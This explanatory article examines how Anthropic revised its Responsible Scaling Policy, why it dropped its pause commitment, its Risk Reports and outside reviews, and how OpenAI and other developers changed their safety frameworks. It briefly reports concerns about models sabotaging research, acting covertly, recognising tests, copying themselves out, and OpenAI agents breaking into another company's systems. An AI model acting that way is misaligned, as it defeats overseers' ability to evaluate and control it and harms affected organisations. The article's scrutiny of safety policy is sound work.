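| Automated research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment systematically, improve attacks on its own safeguards, publish Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument that state-backed users, thieves, malicious employees and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

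Anthropic promises to use the recommendations in its planning and lobbying, but does not commit to following them unilaterally. It expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, and expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk from automated research. Its promises are therefore weakest for some of the most dangerous capabilities, whereas the original policy set stricter requirements at each higher level. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep its own promises.

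Anthropic also promised to make "a significant effort" to match or exceed a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and it could introduce something similar at comparable or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. This promise can raise standards when good safeguards are cheap, but it does little to encourage expensive ones, where competition puts the most pressure on a company.

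### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic reports whether it meets them and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. It hopes that making the goals public will pressure it to make progress, as it believes the old requirements did. The goals have dates, so outsiders can check some of them, but missing one has no consequence under the policy beyond embarrassment.

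Some early goals were modest. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can launch a project without achieving anything, and Anthropic replaced the moonshot goal with more detailed ones.

Another, harder goal concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to match or beat, with its own methods, the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September against its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic set the test and graded the result,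 but it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the goal was probably more than a formality.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally, whereas a system card comes out with a particular model. The report must include the capability tests, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. The company must also disclose when it believes a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from competitors' models.

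Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows the format. The part on misaligned AI consists of a series of claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. This is much more than the 2023 policy required, and it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

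The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether development goes ahead. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to that from other companies' models, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. But Anthropic appoints no outsider at this stage to test the argument that competitors are just as dangerous.

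Anthropic must get a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition holds. The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted copy, must have no financial interest in the company, and publish their criticisms of the report, including its redactions. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request a review even when these conditions don't hold, but those reviews may be private.

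By version 3.4, Anthropic had also narrowed some of the internal checks. Version 3.0 required "separate" internal reviewers to criticise each report, while version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic ask for internal feedback. The policy originally gave all staff with regular clearance access to the unredacted reports. It now guarantees this access to at least 200 employees, and the others receive minimally redacted versions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted one.

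### The threshold for automated AI research

Since version 3.0, the definition of automated AI research has determined both when outside review is required and which models Anthropic's promises to delay apply to. Anthropic has rewritten this threshold more often than any other.

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Reaching it would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described did not need ASL-3 protection, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. It also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

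In version 2.1, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into two levels. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them.

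On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. But it said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed AI R&D-4. The remaining threshold would be met by a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

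This is the clearest case of Anthropic removing a threshold as its models approached it. The practical loss was smaller than the timing suggests. When it launched Opus 4.5, the company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable frontier models, and version 3.0 made sabotage a separate category. But Anthropic no longer had to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and only recommended that developers make a strong argument that they had done so.

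Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defines the remaining threshold more exactly. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

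Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Over two such years it grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so a company doubling the rate would have to grow effective scale roughly 81-fold in a single year. Making every researcher twice as productive might fall well short of that, because research has other bottlenecks.

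In version 3.4, Anthropic added a requirement that progress also be twice the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose that rate was 10 units a year, and that progress would by now have slowed to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. This would count as doubling under version 3.1, but under version 3.4 progress would have to reach 20.

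Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect AI progress that speeds up further AI progress, and a steady overall pace isn't strong evidence of that. This reasoning makes sense for a warning about runaway acceleration but less sense for security, because a model that doubles the progress a laboratory could otherwise make is worth stealing even if the overall pace is steady.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon said it had met the threshold, even with the harder definition. The statement came on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had said that it did not think that particular model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes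 that both statements can be true.

However, they leave the consequences unclear. A Risk Report must have outside review when it covers a highly capable model, but Anthropic could have met the threshold as a company without having released such a model. Reaching the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause unless one of the situations in Appendix A applies.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold met, so it went further than the policy's main trigger required by giving METR a private version of the report and other internal data. Outside access has therefore grown faster than the policy's text suggests.

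The public still cannot check much of METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

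At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Version 3.4 of the policy does not include this restriction. Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He made the promise in a blog post, so Anthropic could presumably change it without the board approval it needs to revise the policy.

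### The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

The policy originally grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons. In version 3.0, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the text and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to reach catastrophic scale.

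A model reaches the lower of the remaining thresholds if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This threshold has changed little since February 2026, and Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for models that reach it.

Version 3.3 made the higher threshold, for novel weapons, easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Previously, a model reached it if it could significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert support produce weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Weapons with consequences comparable to Covid-19 now count. But the model must now be able to stand in for scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, well enough that a team with millions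 of dollars and recent PhD graduates could complete the whole process from design to release.

Anthropic said that the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. The wording is more specific, which addresses part of Campos's criticism of vague thresholds. But a model could now give experts a great deal of help and stay below the threshold, as long as it could not replace one of them. It is unclear whether more or fewer models will cross the new threshold, because the policy contains no estimate of which of the two changes matters more.

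### Security against theft of the weights

Anthropic relaxed its rules on model theft in several steps. In version 2.0, it removed the ASL-2 security standard's commitment to protect against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic reasoned that models under ASL-2 had not reached dangerous capabilities. It also specified more clearly which attackers the ASL-3 standard had to stop.

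In version 2.2, Anthropic widened that list. The ASL-3 standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled employees who work for a foreign government, willingly or under pressure. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, state-backed or not. Anthropic made the change in a footnote on 14 May 2025, days before it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and called it a minor revision.

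Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak a more likely route to that than theft, since only a few employees could steal the model. For AI research, it was more worried about its own models sabotaging its work than about anyone stealing them.

This is a reasonable argument about which danger is more likely, but it is weaker on the consequences of a theft. An insider who published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic also narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. It may have found the old standard mistaken or too hard to meet, and outsiders cannot tell which. Nobody has shown that Anthropic would have failed the earlier version.

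Version 3.0 kept the protections already operating but loosened the requirements for those Anthropic had not yet built. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic kept its classifiers, access controls and security measures, and committed to maintaining them whatever competitors do. Under the old policy, more capable models would have required the ASL-4 security standard, which corresponded to Security Level 4 on a scale by the research institute RAND. Williams and Freund describe Level 4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries, though the scale also has a stricter Level 5. In version 3.0, Level 4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

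Anthropic still thinks models that automate AI research will probably need security of roughly this kind. Anthropic itself plans to research extreme security and monitor its AI development closely. So when it declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, its policy required it to reach the level of security it recommends for such models only if it was clearly ahead of its competitors or all of them had already contained the risk.

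## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause, and did it break a promise?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected to reach capability thresholds before it could build the safeguards they required, and it thought stopping alone would do more harm than good. Its announcement of version 3.0 gave three reasons that it said worked in combination: tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, published a longer defence the same day, adding that the old policy had pressured the company not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

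Karnofsky gave politics less weight than the announcement did. He had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. He had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and saw it mainly as a way to fix design flaws. He also didn't think the models of early 2026 posed a high catastrophic risk.

### Tests that could not settle the question

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help create agreement about risk. When a model reached one, the company would add the safeguards and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the tests proved inconclusive, which left Anthropic in what it calls the "zone of ambiguity".

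Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop weapons. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to expect a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

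Anthropic said it had looked for better evidence by supporting "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people work with real cells and chemicals. It did not name the trial, but the most likely candidate is the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They thank four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations, and their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. Their participants also used Claude without its safety classifiers.

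One detail that fits less well is that on 24 February Karnofsky described the results of a "well-resourced" randomised trial as forthcoming, although Hong and colleagues had dated their paper 18 February. He may have written the passage earlier or meant another trial. He can't have meant the earlier one listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), because that was a paper exercise in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons.

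### What the wet-lab trial found

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants attempted low-risk versions of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

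Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, and two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so on this measure alone, the models might have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

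The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results favour the models. In the model group, 68.8 percent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes with "some confidence" that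 mid-2025 models did not have a large effect.

So the trial only partly supports Anthropic's claim of ambiguity. It could not show whether models help novices a little or not at all, but it was evidence against a large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. But the same forecasters associated even a fivefold benefit in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. People could therefore agree about what a trial found and still disagree about whether the danger was unacceptable.

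The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more skilled users might have benefited more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, agreed in an essay for METR (2026) that this was a problem, since companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. But he thought it was manageable, and proposed running a trial roughly every six months to check whether the quick tests that companies use on each model are still informative. The completed trial cost $1.9 million, which a leading AI company can easily afford, so some of the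 ambiguity exists because nobody has paid for enough evidence. Righetti thought skilled staff were scarcer than money. He also expected much more difficulty in running trials of whether models help experts design novel weapons, which would matter most for the higher thresholds.

Ambiguity alone is not a reason to drop a promise to pause, because Anthropic could have continued to treat models it was unsure about as dangerous, as it did in May 2025. It could do so then because the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. The next level of safeguards would have cost far more, and Anthropic would have had to pay for them on a suspicion it couldn't prove to anyone else.

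### Safeguards that one company could not build in time

Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights to show how hard the higher levels would be to meet. RAND's Security Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. The report describes this level as "currently not possible" and predicts that developers will need help from the national security community to reach it. But the next standard under Anthropic's old policy corresponded to Level 4, so the assessment of Level 5 does not show that the company's next obligation was impossible.

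Karnofsky made a more direct argument. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds for weapons and AI research within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once they did. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

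However, a pause commitment is meant for this situation. The promise was about to become hard to keep because the safeguards were difficult, but the case for dropping it depends on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would do any good.

Karnofsky thought that pausing alone probably would not help in the political environment of early 2026. He expected some companies not far behind Anthropic to treat a pause as an opportunity and to find recruiting and fundraising easier. Since Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous, he thought the company would look "deluded and over-alarmist". He also argued that a call for everyone to stop is more credible when it comes from a company that is winning. He could imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, and had described some in a private document, but did not think he could define them well enough to commit the company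 to them.

Williams and Freund of GovAI put more value on a pause. They thought it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted governments and other companies to act. They didn't think a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but still justified a release would have the same effect. In early 2026, neither they nor Karnofsky could point to a leading company that had tried it.

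Critics also disagree about how much Anthropic contributed to the political climate it now cites. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company's leaders have rarely described the situation with proper urgency. He thinks a company that says it must change its plans because nobody wants some measure should already have been calling loudly for that measure. Williams and Freund write, more mildly, that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, it should push for it harder than it has.

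### Pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared a model had reached one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and bring little public benefit. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he had felt the pressure himself.

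He also thought that the higher requirements had stopped motivating people. The ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks had been difficult but achievable, and many departments had cooperated on them because of the policy. For ASL-4, he thought Anthropic could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make ordinary gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

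Later events give some support to his argument about candour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used a later Risk Report to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and to disclose a serious gap in its biological safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, when meeting that threshold no longer required it to stop. But Anthropic had also disclosed failures under the old policy, including the late evaluations of 2024, so it might have been as candid without the change.

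Removing the penalty did not guarantee good analysis either. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the first Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded there that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument.

If the promise put so much pressure on Anthropic's judgement, it must have threatened something the company valued, so it was not empty. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky favoured outside review but did not want to commit to it early. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and would have great credibility even if it criticised the company unfairly. Reviewers without conflicts of interest were also hard to find, because many people in AI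 safety know Anthropic's employees socially, and non-profits might hope for donations from them. These obstacles are real, but METR has since shown that an outside organisation can do at least part of the work.

### When a promise binds: an illustration

A company will keep a promise to pause only if pausing harms it less than any way of avoiding the pause would. The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

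Suppose a pause would do a company 10 units of harm, 7 from losing ground to rivals who carry on and 3 from delayed income. Openly breaking its promise to pause would do 12 units of harm through resignations, lost customers and lost trust. If these were the only options, the company would pause. But if it could also revise the promise first and explain its reasons, with only 4 units of harm, it would do that instead, even though breaking the promise would have been more harmful to it than keeping it.

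| Situation | Pause | Break the promise | Revise it | Use an escape clause | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cannot revise | 10 | 12 | – | – | Pause |
| The company can revise | 10 | 12 | 4 | – | Revise |
| It can revise, and has a lenient escape clause | 10 | 12 | 4 | 2 | Use the clause |
| It can revise, but rivals pause too | 3 | 12 | 4 | – | Pause |
| It can revise, with a fine of 7 for breaking its own policy | 10 | 19 | 4 | – | Revise |
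| It can revise, with a fine of 7 for lacking the safeguards | 10 | 19 | 11 | – | Pause |

An escape clause weakens the promise only if using it harms a company less than the other ways out. METR's 2023 version required a developer using the clause to admit that its scaling was no longer safe. If the harm from that admission were 11, no company in this example would use the clause.

When rivals pause too, the company no longer falls behind them, so it loses only 3 by pausing. It then keeps the same promise without any new penalty. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case for joint action.

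The effect of a fine depends on what the law punishes. If the law fines the company only for violating its own published policy, the company can still change the policy at a cost of 4. If the law fines it for operating without the safeguards, whatever its policy says, revising the policy no longer avoids the fine and costs 11. A law that also stopped the company's rivals would reduce the cost of pausing to 3.

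The example leaves out the company's own concern about safety. That concern counts against every alternative to a pause if its leaders think continuing is dangerous, but it counts against pausing if they think, as Anthropic's do, that the world is safer with their company at the frontier.

### What Anthropic led people to believe

In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear under what conditions the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence that committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Mowshowitz considers this good evidence that employees presented the policy as a strong commitment. Hubinger has since answered that he was only describing the policy's conditions, and never claimed that Anthropic would not change them.

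Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. These are a critic's recollections of private conversations. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, also thinks that the company and many of its employees gave a much more "ironclad" impression of the commitments in 2023 and 2024 than the new policy reflects. He said this showed poor judgement, including on his part.

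It is harder to establish whether people relied on that impression. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate strictly. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but he thought it was meant to make regulation more likely. Karnofsky was surprised by how few people said specifically who had promised them what, or which decisions they had based on those promises.

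Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken important promises that people relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. But he thought announcing the change was better than silently breaking the policy later. Habryka went further, calling the old policy unworkable and saying that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he thought people should still hold the company accountable for having made the promise. So one can think both that Anthropic broke its word and that it should not have paused.

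Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping advanced AI development, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader searched for an earlier public statement of this and found none, although another remembered him making such predictions in conversation in 2024. Campos, by contrast, published his warning about escape clauses in 2023.

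### What the text allowed

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company could always revise the policy. The policy allowed changes with the board's approval, and after October 2024 a footnote explained when the company might lower its safeguards because of a competitor. Karnofsky had earlier written about escape clauses and described company promises mainly as a route to regulation. Even Habryka acknowledged that Karnofsky had presented the policy to him as a weaker commitment than other employees had. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

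The footnote only partly supports this defence. It covered only cases in which Anthropic would add little to the risk because of a less careful competitor, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models. Anthropic did not invoke it. Mowshowitz points out that under the new policy Anthropic is willing to reach a threshold first, even if it adds more than a little risk. A careful reader of the footnote would have known about an exception for particular circumstances, but would not have expected Anthropic to remove the rule.

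The general right to revise is a better defence, because nobody could have written a sound policy in 2023 for every model that would follow. Karnofsky said he had always expected fundamental changes, as in other new projects he had worked on. But critics distinguish between adjusting the safeguards as the company learns more and abandoning the if-then structure itself. If the right to revise also covers abandoning that structure, the original policy only described Anthropic's plans at the time, and the company should have presented it that way. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to say that it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them.

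On balance, Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense, although it had reserved the right to change the policy. It told the public that it would pause under certain conditions, its employees defended this as a serious commitment, and it withdrew the commitment when it expected those conditions to arise. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic gave this impression, but he does not accept that revising a policy because it has turned out badly is dishonourable.

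### Why GovAI's researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because they thought Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models that posed unacceptable risks. After studying the new version more closely, they became more positive.

They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and introduce other measures, which they considered the best choice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought it was giving up less than other critics believed. They also noted that no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in such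 a structured way.

Williams and Freund still worried that the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might use its example to weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent. They also worried that Anthropic would still largely assess its own work. It could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability. Williams and Freund thought these would be a relatively small burden. They left open whether the new policy would be a net improvement, because that depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

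Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger increases gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold that requires a pause creates such a moment, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

### Principle or commercial pressure?

The evidence best supports the explanation that Anthropic dropped the promise because keeping it was about to become a heavy burden. Ambiguous tests made it harder to persuade others to share that burden, and the political climate made it unlikely that governments would force them to. But the company had coped with ambiguous tests and weak regulation when the required safeguards were manageable. Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

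The timing also fits this explanation. Nine months after the revision, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, an earlier version of that threshold would have required much stronger security. However, the revision was not a hurried reaction to one model or rival. Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of a new approach in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published it.

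None of this shows whether Anthropic's motives were mainly commercial or principled. A company that only wanted to protect its revenue would have dropped the promise before it took effect, and would have had good reason to do so openly, since a last-minute change would look worse. A company that sincerely believed the world was safer with it at the frontier would have done the same. Anthropic's theory of how it makes AI safer depends on staying competitive, so its commercial interests and stated principles usually lead to the same decision.

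The more candid reports are some evidence that Karnofsky's concern about distorted judgement was genuine. But Anthropic did not adopt the undemanding promises that Williams and Freund suggested, even though a minimum safety budget would hardly have made it lose the race. A better test would come if Anthropic had a clear lead and a delay would be expensive, because its new policy still requires it to wait in some such cases. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at significant cost to itself.

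## Did other developers adopt such policies, and did those hold?

Most of the leading developers adopted a safety framework, but they kept rewriting their promises. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with a framework in March 2026, which matches METR's 2025 total of twelve. OpenAI, the best example of what happened after adoption, still promises to halt development at its highest capability thresholds, but in 2025 it added an exception that depends on competitors' actions and stopped tracking some of the original dangers. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its framework.

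### The Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. A few days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

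The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They would continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them.

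This promise has no exception for competitors, so on paper it is stricter than METR's original proposal, which had an escape clause. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a footnote allows it to define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the context of deployment. A company could therefore set a threshold only for the risk its model adds to that from competitors' models, and comply even as the total risk grows. The commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic could argue that this covers its 2026 decision to drop its pause commitment, although that decision is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain.

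When the companies signed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, and only Anthropic had largely turned one of its thresholds into specific tests. The Paris deadline seems to have had an effect, because Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and others published frameworks shortly before the summit. xAI published only a draft, which it finished that August. METR's list of twelve includes ten of the original signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu are not on it.

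METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks. Every original signatory had agreed to such a condition in Seoul, so at least two of the ten that published frameworks left out the strongest part of what they had signed.

### How OpenAI's first framework worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, both with and without safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

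For example, a model that could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a weapon would be rated high without safeguards. OpenAI could still release it if refusals, monitoring or restricted access reduced the rating to medium, which meant the model could help people who were already experts create a known threat. The safeguards therefore had to limit the model's help to attackers to that level.

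The limit on development was less clear. A critical model could do harm while inside the company, for example by copying itself out. OpenAI did not specify which safeguards would lower such a model's risk from critical to high. It also exempted work that made models safer from the limit, and called a pause "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". A Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company would recommend what to do, but OpenAI's leadership could decide without it, and the board could reverse the decision.

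### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the Paris summit that it was revising its thresholds and safeguards. Two months later, it published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. For the remaining levels, High and Critical, it promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both levels require these safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

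Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. The change was smaller than that suggests. The old limit applied to the risk rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if it was well protected. But the standard for safeguards became less precise, because they used to have to bring the risk down to a level OpenAI had described and now have to reduce it by an amount OpenAI considers sufficient.

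A critique on LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a similar objection. It calls the new structure more sensible and praises the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the first version barely mentioned. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

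OpenAI also loosened some thresholds and tightened others. In 2023, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known biological or chemical weapon. Under the 2025 version, a model is Critical only if it enables a highly dangerous new threat or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model that let untrained people make known weapons could therefore be rated High instead of Critical.

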